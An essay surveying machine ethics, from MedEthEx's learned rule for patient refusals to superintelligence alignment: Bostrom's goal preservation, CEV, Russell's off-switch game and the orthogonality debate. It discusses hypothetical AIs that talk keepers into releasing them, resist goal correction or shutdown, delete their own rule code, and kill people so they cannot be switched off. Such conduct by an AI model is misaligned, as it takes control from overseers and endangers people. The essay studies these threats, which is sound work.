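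But the same arithmetic can recommend killing one person to save five. A program that follows a theory strictly will follow it even where most people think it goes wrong. Theories made of several rules also need a way to resolve conflicts between them. In 2006, Tom Powers studied whether a machine could follow Kant's ethics, and considered having it reject any new rule that contradicts the ones it already holds. It is hard to see why a rule should take priority just because the machine adopted it first.

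Bottom-up designs start from cases. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on examples of killing and letting die, each with a label of acceptable or unacceptable, and it gave plausible answers to cases it hadn't seen. But such a network can't give reasons, and its answers can depend too heavily on the particular examples in its training. Guarini concluded that principles were needed as well, because a machine that can't revise what it learned has to rely on its designers having made no mistakes. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki wanted household robots to search the web for people's opinions and imitate the majority, which would make the robots about as ethical as whatever people happen to write. (Language models, which later picked up moral judgment from enormous amounts of text, took the bottom-up route much further.)

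A hybrid combines starting principles with learning from cases, and Wallach and Allen thought this the most promising approach. In Ronald Arkin's design for autonomous weapons, the laws of war constrain what the weapon may do, and a learning module can tighten those constraints after a bad result. People still have to choose a hybrid's principles and supply the right answers for it to learn from.

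### MedEthEx

The Andersons and the computer scientist Chris Armen built a hybrid called MedEthEx, which advises on a single type of dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health professional has recommended, the professional cannot force it and must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

MedEthEx draws on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that a stronger one can override a weaker one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger. Anderson and colleagues thought this let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, so they wanted a procedure for deciding. MedEthEx uses three duties from a standard textbook of medical ethics, and each action gets a score on each duty.

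| Duty | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| Nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) | −2 if the action will probably cause severe harm that was preventable, up to +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm |
| Beneficence (doing good) | −2 if the other action would probably have improved the patient's life significantly, up to +2 if this one probably will |
| Respect for autonomy | −1 for trying again; +1 for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous; +2 for accepting one that is |

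A patient's refusal is fully autonomous if they understand the situation and are sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as pressure from relatives or lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

The team trained the program on four cases. The scores below are in the order harm, good, autonomy.

| The patient | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
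| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| Refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would bring a few more months, believing the cancer is gone | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
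| Is depressed and refuses simple surgery to remove a large facial growth | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program works with differences, subtracting the scores of one action from those of the other. In the antibiotic case, accepting minus trying again gives −4, −4, +3. Swapping the two actions in each case gives four examples of the wrong preference. A technique called inductive logic programming then looks for conditions that fit all the right preferences and none of the wrong ones. With Δ for the first action's score minus the second's, MedEthEx learned to prefer the first action if at least one of these lines is true:

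- Δautonomy ≥ 3
- Δharm ≥ −1, Δgood ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
- Δharm ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
- Δgood ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

Under this rule, the professional should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or a large loss of benefit. Otherwise, the professional should accept the refusal. In a new case, severe pain leads a patient to refuse a treatment that would prevent severe harm but do no other good. Subtracting the scores for accepting from the scores for trying again gives 4 for preventing harm, 0 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. These values make the third line of the rule true, so the advice is to try again.

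There are only 18 possible cases, because the harm and the lost benefit each have three levels and the refusal either is or isn't fully autonomous. The rule accepts all nine autonomous refusals and challenges seven of the other nine. Anderson and colleagues report that four training cases were enough to get the other 14 right.

They rejected the simpler method of giving each duty a fixed weight, and we can show with arithmetic that this method fails. Let n be the weight on avoiding harm and a the weight on respecting autonomy. The professional should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous and risks some harm, even if no benefit is at stake, which requires 2n > 2a. But the professional should accept a fully autonomous refusal that risks severe harm, which requires 4n < 3a. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, because the first requires n to be greater than a and the second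 requires n to be less than three-quarters of a.

The right answers came from a 1989 book on medical decisions by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the team's own ethicist, whose views the team took to reflect a general consensus. The answers used to check the other 14 cases came from much the same sources. The result therefore shows that a program can recover the rule behind a set of expert judgments from very few examples, but it can't show that the judgments are right.

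Most of the difficulty also comes before the program starts weighing the options, because a person has to judge whether the cancer patient is deluded, though the program asks questions to help. If the patient is not deluded and has simply decided against more treatment, the autonomy score for accepting that decision rises from +1 to +2, and the advice changes from trying again to persuade the patient to accepting the decision.

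The Andersons reused the rule in EthEl, a program that reminds patients to take their medicine and decides when to tell a doctor that they haven't. Telling the doctor replaces trying again as one of the options the rule weighs. The doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and over how many hours, and the scores change as time passes until the rule favours telling the doctor. Meier, Hein and colleagues later built an adviser for a wider range of hospital dilemmas, described in *METHAD*.

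### Whether to build moral machines at all

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the reasons machine ethicists had given for building artificial moral agents and found none sufficient. They argue mainly that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. The AI system Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack, but a human operator makes the decision.

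In "Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argue that designers already know how to keep machines from hurting people. Lawnmowers have guards, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. They say such precautions make a machine safe, and that calling it "moral" invites people to believe that it cares about them. They also point out that machine ethicists say robots will be too complex to predict, yet promise that moral reasoning will make the public trust them. They object that the hope of machines reasoning about morals better than people do presupposes a standard of moral truth that nobody has agreed on. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills.

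The eight contributors to Poulsen and colleagues replied separately and did not agree. The roboticist Alan Winfield accepted that explicit ethical agents were not inevitable, but he thought a moratorium was premature because only a few laboratory prototypes existed and nobody had started developing commercial ones. Adam Poulsen argued that a machine can be both safe and moral if safety comes first. For example, a self-driving wheelchair could respect an impatient user's independence by letting them take over the steering, then take back control just before a collision.

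Fabio Fossa gives the best reply, which is that Corti helps a person do a job, so we can learn little from it about jobs that no person is doing. Driving takes moral judgment when people do it, and a driverless car needs some substitute for that judgment unless its makers choose to ignore the problem. The car can't wait for a human decision because events on the road happen too fast.

Formosa and Ryan respond to the lack of agreement in ethics by pointing to broad agreement within some narrow areas, including medical ethics. They would rather ask which moral machines suit which purposes than argue for or against all of them. They also read the critics as wanting only implicit agents, in Moor's sense, which makes the dispute much smaller than it looks. One of the critics' own examples is an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. The robot will either bring it or not, and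 safety engineering alone doesn't determine which it should do. The designer can fix the answer in advance or give the robot a principle for working it out. Fixing it in advance works for a machine with one narrow job but gets harder as the job becomes more open-ended.

Both sides had in mind much the same modest machine, supervised by people. Anderson and colleagues built an adviser first partly because the public would accept it more easily and partly because it could hand difficult cases back to its user. Bad advice from MedEthEx has no effect unless a professional follows it, and the most drastic action EthEl can take is to call a doctor. The Andersons wanted the blame for a machine's bad behaviour to stay with its designers and builders. Moor did not expect full ethical agents in the foreseeable future. Even Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, wrote that the prospect of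 machines following moral principles "seems as remote today as the word 'robot' is old", and was sceptical about a technological singularity. None of them had planned for a machine that could outwit its supervisor, and by 2009 writers who worried about superintelligence were listing the field's assumptions.

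## Machine ethics applied to superintelligence, 2003 to 2012

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published two years before the first symposium on machine ethics, Bostrom (2003) asked what motives people should give a machine they could not overrule. He thought people should not picture a superintelligence as just another tool, because it could make its own plans and, even on an isolated computer, might persuade its keepers to let it out. Its motives also need not resemble ours. It might sincerely want to serve people and have no urge to revolt, or it might want only to make paperclips and resist every attempt to change that goal.

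Bostrom proposed friendliness as a superintelligent machine's top goal and argued that a friendly machine would stay friendly, just as someone who really cares about you wants to go on caring about you. In general, an agent whose top goal is X has a reason not to become something that wants Y if that would make X less likely. Bostrom called this point elementary, and it nearly is for an agent with one explicit top goal. He doubted that people have such a goal, and took the argument as a reason to build the machine differently from us. But the same reasoning gives a machine built to make paperclips a reason to keep that goal, so programmers who get the goal wrong may have no chance to correct it.

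The builders of a superintelligence could go wrong by designing it to serve only themselves, or by making an honest mistake. Such a mistake might produce a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, or a world that looks desirable now but has lost something essential to human flourishing. Bostrom suggested that people who are unsure how to value an outcome could ask the machine to estimate how they would judge it if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think.

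Despite these risks, Bostrom wanted people to create superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care. He reasoned that if advanced nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, whereas a superintelligence that came first could deal with nanotechnology for them. Suppose, for example, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% risk. People would then have a 72% chance of surviving both (0.9 × 0.8) and an 80% chance of surviving superintelligence alone. But if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence to 30%, the chance of survival falls to 70%, and waiting would be better. The argument therefore depends on how much care people give up for speed, which Bostrom did not estimate.

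### Hibbard's proposal to regulate machine motives

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin raised superintelligence with machine ethicists in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), a paper for their symposium that year. He began by noting that people are roughly equal in intelligence, which he thought was one reason societies had moved towards equal rights. Much more intelligent machines would end that equality. A person can know about 200 others well, but a machine might know everybody, which would give it great power to predict and manipulate economics and politics.

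Hibbard wanted governments to regulate the motives of intelligent machines, because designers can choose those motives, whereas people got theirs from evolution. He sought a middle way between banning the machines and leaving their developers alone. He thought regulation would require a public movement like the one for consumer safety, public funding to help regulated projects beat illegal ones, and international treaties.

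Hibbard wanted regulators to require that machines be motivated by the long-term life satisfaction of all humans. He thought of minds as reinforcement learners, systems that learn to act in ways that bring rewards. Their discount rate (how much value a reward loses with each year of delay) determines whether they favor people's immediate pleasure over their later happiness. Suppose a drug gives someone 10 units of happiness now but lowers their happiness by 3 units a year for the next ten years. A machine that halves the value of happiness with each year of delay counts the total loss as about 3 units and supplies the drug. A machine that takes off 5% a year counts the loss as about 23 units and refuses.

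Hibbard added rules to prevent problems he foresaw. The machine should put the least happy people first, a principle he took from the philosopher John Rawls, so that a majority couldn't oppress a minority. It should also keep counting the dead, at the lowest possible score, so that it wouldn't kill people who are inconsolably unhappy. These two rules conflict. Once anybody has died, the least happy person is someone the machine can never help, and a machine that considers only the worst-off has no reason to help anyone else. Hibbard noticed that inconsolable people could cause this problem, but not that the dead would. A programmer could tell the machine to move on to the next-worst-off person, but would then have to get that rule right too.

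Hibbard's critics had a simpler objection, which was that a machine that values expressions of human happiness would make huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard called this absurd, because it assumes that a superintelligence would be worse than we are at recognising people. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky attacks a 2001 version of the proposal, in which simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their emotional values.

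The objection works against the 2001 version. A superintelligence could know that a doll isn't a person and still prefer dolls, if dolls score higher on the test the engineers built in. The 2005 version is harder to attack, because the machine keeps relearning how to recognise people and their happiness. But Hibbard didn't supply the standard it needs to tell a correction from a mistake.

### Four assumptions that fail for a superintelligence

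Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, explained why existing work on moral machines might not apply to superintelligence. They borrowed a distinction from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. A *situation-action machine* has rules for responding to particular stimuli, while a *choice machine* has a utility function over outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

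A night-care robot with the rule "if the patient falls, press the alarm" will press the button even when the alarm is broken. A choice machine whose utility function favours the patient being found in time can shout for a neighbour instead. It can also break down the neighbour's door if nothing in its utility function counts against that. Most real designs are somewhere in between, and MedEthEx, which has a fixed rule for accepting or challenging a refusal, is nearer the rule-following robot.

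Fixed rules work as long as conditions stay as the designers expected. Shulman and colleagues listed four conditions that machine ethicists had relied on, and the design problem that arises when each fails. The middle column of the table below shows why each condition is safe to assume for EthEl, the Andersons' medicine reminder.

| Assumption | Why it holds for EthEl | Problem if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
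| People design the machine, and it can't alter its own architecture | Its makers chose its rule | The machine must not want to rewrite its goals |
| People are more powerful, so they can give it reasons to cooperate | Anyone can unplug it | It must want the same outcomes as people for their own sake, because it could impose its own |
| People can test it in conditions much like those of its real use | Patients miss doses in much the same ways from week to week | Motives that were harmless in a weaker machine may be catastrophic in a stronger one |
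| Design proceeds in small steps, under supervision | Programmers can correct the next version | An intelligence explosion could leave the machine free to pursue whatever goals it has at that point |

The second and third problems make each other worse. A machine that is weaker than the people overseeing it may behave well because it shares their goals or because it expects them to switch it off if it misbehaves, and a test at that stage may not reveal which. The four assumptions can also fail separately. Someone who expects slow progress can keep the last assumption and much of the third, but a program doesn't have to be superintelligent to edit its own code.

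Shulman and colleagues concluded that people would have to build something close to a choice machine, with values that fully reflect humanity's. They said this is hard because people can't see the causes of their own moral intuitions. Mistakes in this design are also riskier, because a choice machine with a bad utility function keeps pursuing the wrong outcome competently, while the night-care robot with a bad rule is useless when the alarm breaks.

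### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, ask what such a machine would do with the moral theories philosophers already have. They imagine an unstoppable genie that promises to return in fifty years, when you must give it a set of consistent moral principles. It will enforce them with great precision throughout the universe, forever. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent theory anyone tells it. They call it the Golem Genie, after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly as it is told, in one case polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

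The genie has *superpower*, meaning that it can reshape the world and so reaches its goals by efficient methods that nobody expected. It also has *literalness*, meaning that it acts only on precise specifications, with no common sense to infer what people meant. A weak but literal genie would merely be annoying, and a powerful genie that cared about what people meant might be wonderful.

Suppose someone gives the genie hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that only pleasure is good. It might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. Defining pleasure as something that happens in human brains doesn't help much. Neuroscientists describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, so the machine could add the maximum gloss to whatever experience is easiest to produce, such as lying motionless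 on the ground.

Negative utilitarianism, which aims to minimise suffering, fares worse. The genie would painlessly kill everyone.

Giving the genie the goal of satisfying people's desires could also end badly. People's desires contradict one another, so no possible world satisfies all of them. If the genie's score is the share of desires it satisfies, a very good society might reach 90%, but the genie would reach 100% by rewiring people's brains so that they want nothing except to lie on the ground.

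Fixed rules, which seem like the natural protection, have problems whether engineers put them outside a machine's goals or inside them. Rules added from outside will be obstacles to those goals, and the machine could delete the code that contains them or build a second machine without them. To put the rules inside the goals, engineers have to define words like "harm" and "human", and defining harm as pain raises the same problem as defining pleasure.

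Muehlhauser and Helm also distrust machines that learn ethics from examples, because a machine may learn the wrong lesson. They repeat a story about an army neural network that seemed to recognise tanks in a forest but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story may be a legend, but trained networks do make this kind of mistake.

### False theories or dangerous maximizing

None of this proves the theories false, and Muehlhauser and Helm don't quite claim that it does. They call their cases intuition pumps and admit they can't show that every moral theory would fail. They list about a dozen theories they did not examine, including virtue ethics and the Ross-style duties that MedEthEx uses.

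The cases also fail for different reasons. With hedonistic utilitarianism, the genie does what the theory recommends. If pleasure is the only good, a universe packed with it is the best one, and a convinced hedonist can reply that our disgust is a prejudice. Anyone who trusts that disgust has evidence that people value other things too, but Robert Nozick had already reached that conclusion in 1974 by imagining a machine that supplies pleasant experiences. The genie example is more vivid than Nozick's but provides no stronger evidence. The same is largely true of negative utilitarianism, to which philosophers had raised the killing objection since the 1950s.

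The desire case shows less, because a defender can say that only the desires people have now matter, not ones that a machine implants. The genie example would then show that the formula was badly written, not that the theory is false. The corrected formula may have another loophole, but a theory can be true even if nobody has managed to state it in a form that is safe to give a machine.

The test is unfair to fixed rules. A duty not to kill forbids each agent to kill, but it doesn't require anyone to minimize killings across the universe or force other people to comply. The genie treats every principle as something to enforce everywhere, which suits theories about good outcomes but distorts theories about how to act. A machine that never killed anyone would be a modest success for the rule. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that engineers may be unable to build a powerful machine that keeps to the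 rule in spirit, but that would be a limit of engineering rather than a flaw in the rule.

The argument does support the practical conclusion that nobody has yet written down a moral theory that would be safe to give irrevocably to a powerful optimizer. One bad definition could make even a true theory lethal in such a machine, though a false theory might do little harm if people could switch the machine off. But the danger comes from a machine that is at once powerful, literal, impossible to correct and trying to maximize something. Removing any one of these properties would help, so finding the right values is not the only way to reduce the danger.

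### A procedure for finding values

Muehlhauser and Helm looked for a solution in human values. They cite evidence that people don't know their own values. In one experiment, men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers then used sleight of hand to give some of them the other photograph. Few noticed, and those who didn't readily explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite studies in which bad smells or a feeling of cleanliness changed people's moral judgments. Later attempts to reproduce such effects found small ones or none, but the point about self-knowledge doesn't depend on those studies.

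People who can't list their values might still be able to specify a procedure for finding them. Similarly, two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on an experiment that would settle the question, without knowing the answer in advance.

Philosophers had already described procedures of this sort, called ideal preference or full information theories. These theories start from the observation that people have desires about their own desires. For example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and Ryan, after a brain injury, no longer desires his wife but wishes he did. An ideal preference theory takes a person's present desires, corrects them for missing facts, and adjusts them towards the desires the person wants to have, until the two agree. According to the theory, what is good for Mary is what she would want at the end of this process. Muehlhauser and Helm liked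 that such a procedure leaves room for moral progress, whereas a fixed list of values would keep the morality of the year the programmers wrote it.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already turned the idea into a goal for an AI. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred really wants box B. Coherent extrapolated volition, usually shortened to CEV, extends this to everyone alive:

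1. *More knowledge.* The AI predicts what each person would want if they knew the relevant facts.
2. *More thought.* It predicts what they would want after thinking longer or more cleverly. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way after another week.
3. *Self-improvement.* It moves each person towards the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. The man Fred hopes to become would be horrified, so the killing is not part of Fred's volition.
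4. *Company.* People change one another's minds, so the prediction covers how they would develop together.
5. *Coherence.* The AI acts only where many people's predicted wishes agree and strong opposition doesn't cancel them. This is not a majority vote, because a weak and confused wish of 60% of people can lose to a strong and clear wish of 10%.

Three things weaken the case for acting on a prediction of what a person would wish. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, *muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

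Yudkowsky intended CEV only as a starting point. In his proposal, the AI should replace itself or stop if people's informed wishes favour a different procedure or no AI at all. He contrasted this approach with giving a machine a list of great moral principles. If human values have 245 components and the list captures ten of them perfectly, the machine will give no weight to the other 235.

### Two people and a lake

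The procedure is easier to judge in a small case. Ana and Ben own a lake. Ana wants to drain it because she thinks its mosquitoes carry malaria. Ben wants to keep it because its fish feed his family. But the mosquitoes are harmless, and the fish are full of mercury. If Ana and Ben knew this, both would want people to stop eating the fish, which neither has asked for. Ana would lose her original reason to drain the lake, and Ben would lose his to keep it.

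Now suppose that after much thought, Ana wants to build homes there for people who have none, and Ben wants to leave one wild place alone. Each fully understands the other's reasons but isn't persuaded by them. Under CEV, the AI would act on the shared wish about the fish and leave the rest to Ana and Ben.

This is sensible but not neutral, because Ben gets what he wants if nobody does anything. Yudkowsky at first built in this kind of bias deliberately, requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Later in the same paper he made those rules optional, because they could make good changes too hard.

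### Whose wishes, and whether they converge

Yudkowsky gives the programmers no extra say. In a later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he defends counting living people but not animals or the dead. He argues that the AI can include animals later if the informed wishes of the living favour it, whereas including them at the start could lock in a mistake. He recognises that the same argument would let the programmers count only themselves, but replies that living people can object and withdraw their support, so counting them all equally is the obvious bargain.

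A reader disputes this in a comment on the page, arguing that equal shares are a strange choice if the aim is to avoid conflict, because they take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

The rule for combining people's wishes can also go badly wrong. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning, which he credits to Thomas Cederborg, against having people bargain under the threat that a randomly chosen person will decide everything if they fail to agree. Suppose 99% of people would create a world worth 1 to everybody, and 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everybody else. For the majority, the random choice has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Getting nothing is worth 0, so the majority would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell.

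Nobody knows how far informed wishes would converge. Yudkowsky hoped that hatreds would cancel out, because each group hates a different enemy, while the wishes of people who love everyone would add up. He offered no evidence for this and took the opposite possibility seriously. If only 20% of people turned out to care about kindness, the majority might allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them. He saw no way to rule this out in advance without imposing the programmers' own values. The remaining safeguard was a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and approves or rejects it.

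Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a Christian and a Muslim might converge after learning that neither of their gods exists. But the example works only because it assumes that both are wrong about the question they disagree on.

The result may also depend on the route. If Ben spends a month with homeless families and then a summer at the lake, he may end up with different views than if he did these in the opposite order, though he would have the same information either way. Yudkowsky conceded that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final answers, each of them best by its own standard. He was content with that as long as all of them were good places to live. This seems to me the most damaging concession in the paper, 

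because the programmers would need some standard of their own to say which places are good, and CEV was supposed to spare them from choosing one.

By the time of the Arbital account, Yudkowsky considered CEV far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI. He thought the first one should carry out a limited task, and that people could agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards.

### Machines that stay uncertain

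In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. Unlike the Golem Genie, it never treats a written goal as final.

Russell and colleagues used a simple game to show why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose the machine assigns a 60% probability to its plan being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% probability to its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine waits, an owner who knows the plan's value will approve it if it is good and switch the machine off if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore does better by waiting, even without a rule that tells it to obey.

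The result weakens if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability p, waiting is worth 6 − 10p, which beats acting only if p is below 0.4. If the machine becomes 95% sure of its plan, p has to be below 0.05. In this example, the machine defers only while it considers the owner less likely than itself to be wrong. That is reasonable if the machine's confidence is justified, but a machine that is mistaken about human preferences could also become confident, and would then stop deferring to the owner.

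It could easily get that picture wrong, because people don't always choose what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that researchers commonly assume a person picks option c with probability

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

where EU(c) is the option's expected utility to the person and β measures how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they nearly always choose the best option. But reversing the signs of both β and the utilities leaves every probability the same. From choices alone, then, a machine can't tell someone who pursues what they want from someone who reliably does the opposite. Nobody believes the second description of an ordinary person, but the machine has to get the reason for rejecting it from somewhere other than the choices.

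### Objections to using preferences at all

Besides objecting to this formula, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build their preferences out of values and reasons, and that some values can't be compared on a single scale. They also deny that a rational agent has to maximize expected utility. If they are right, advanced AI doesn't have to be a choice machine of the kind Shulman and colleagues thought necessary, and engineers could build more limited, tool-like systems.

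They accept informed preferences, the basis of CEV, as a partial solution. Informed preferences work when somebody changes their mind because they have learned something, but not when a person simply changes or has come to want less because of an oppressive life. In those cases, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

They propose instead to align each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and to have the people affected negotiate those standards. No single machine would then have to work out what all of humanity wants. Ana and Ben could agree on how a surveyor's AI should behave without agreeing about the lake. But the proposal works best in a world of many limited systems that people can still correct. If one machine could impose its own preferences on everyone, as Shulman and colleagues feared, people could not enforce the standards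 they had negotiated.

Researchers have mostly continued to use preferences. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 much-cited papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in their place, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. The sample came from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, which partly explains the emphasis on preferences. The annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. In one of the papers, the researchers who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions did say whose preferences they had used, writing that they had aligned it with a specific group of people, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

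## Whether greater intelligence brings better morals: the dispute since 2010

Choosing values for a machine would matter much less if any sufficiently intelligent machine found the right ones for itself. Fox and Shulman (2010) argue in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* that people should not count on this. They consider three ways intelligence might make a machine kinder. The machine might find that treating people well is in its interest, it might acquire a lasting disposition to do so, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake.

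An agent benefits from treating people well when they can monitor, reward and punish it. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Fox's point that people may be unable to do any of this to a superintelligence. A lasting disposition to treat people well could be useful to a machine whose partners can inspect its goals. Bostrom later described an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal because others will then make deals with it. But such a machine would have to need something from people. Fox and Shulman concluded that none of the three routes was likely to work unless designers deliberately aimed for benevolence.

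### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard wording. The thesis is that an agent could, in principle, have almost any level of intelligence together with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the axis at right angles to it, where each point is a possible mind. He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at finding means to ends.

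His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn all the matter it could reach into paperclips, including people. The goal's absurdity makes it a good test case, because if great intelligence could serve this goal, it could serve nearly any other. The example is an illustration of what could exist, not a prediction that anyone will build a paperclip maximizer.

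Bostrom's colleague Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, points out that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down can't function. Setting such cases aside, Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. Anyone who denies this has to say that, for some such goal, a rich society with a million years to work on the problem could not build an efficient machine that pursued it, even if a powerful being had truthfully threatened to destroy the society unless it succeeded. As Armstrong says, that is extraordinarily hard to believe.

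Bostrom says in a note to his paper that his orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, and that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy. The thesis, read this way, does not support the stronger claim that people are likely to build intelligent machines with bad goals. Similarly, a bridge player can be dealt thirteen spades, but the chance is about one in 635 billion, so nobody plans for it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers defend the weaker claim and then rely on the stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

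Bostrom took one step towards the strong reading when he wrote that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values. That is a claim about engineering, and the thesis provides no evidence for it. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

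The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the thesis can't do the job its defenders want from it. (This is Michael Cannon, not Lincoln.) They reconstruct the case for existential risk from two premises:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

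The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, which people have and a superintelligence would have more of. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. The argument therefore equivocates on "intelligence".

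If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting sand could come to question that goal. A machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, is not dangerous because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the world outside the game, including its own power supply and the people who could turn it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that could escape human control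 would need the general's kind of intelligence. They ask why such a machine would never consider whether its own goal was worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go player, AlphaGo+++. People who warn of existential risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everybody would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary.

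Müller and Cannon consider two ways to justify it. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to find out by reflecting. But then human extinction is bad only relative to some people's goals, and Müller and Cannon complain that those who warn of extinction have neither stated this assumption nor defended it. The second is that the machine sees that its goal is wrong but isn't moved to change it. This claim would need its own argument and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They concede that they could be wrong, and that AI with merely instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

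### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied within months that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and might sometimes do so, but argues that it would judge any other goal by the one it already has. Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches to protecting ecosystems. It would then rate keeping its goal as a million times better.

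Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximizer changes its goal to protecting ecosystems, the stronger machine will instead maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximizer rewrites its goal because doing so yields the most paperclips.

Häggström answers the complaint about an arbitrary line by distinguishing the ability to consider a statement from the ability to conclude that it is true. AlphaGo+++ can consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility", other things being equal. If utility means games of Go won, the statement is false, and an intelligent machine will reject it like any other false claim. If utility means pleasure minus suffering, the machine can agree that the statement is true and carry on anyway, because its only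 goal is to win at Go.

The charge of equivocation can be answered. A machine that could outmanoeuvre people would have to predict them, which it would do badly if it could not follow moral reasoning. So instrumental intelligence, at the level the first premise requires, already includes the ability to think about ethics. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what a machine pursues, because being able to question a goal isn't a reason to give it up. Müller and Cannon do rule out the explanation that a superintelligence would be dangerous because it was too narrow to think about anything but its task.

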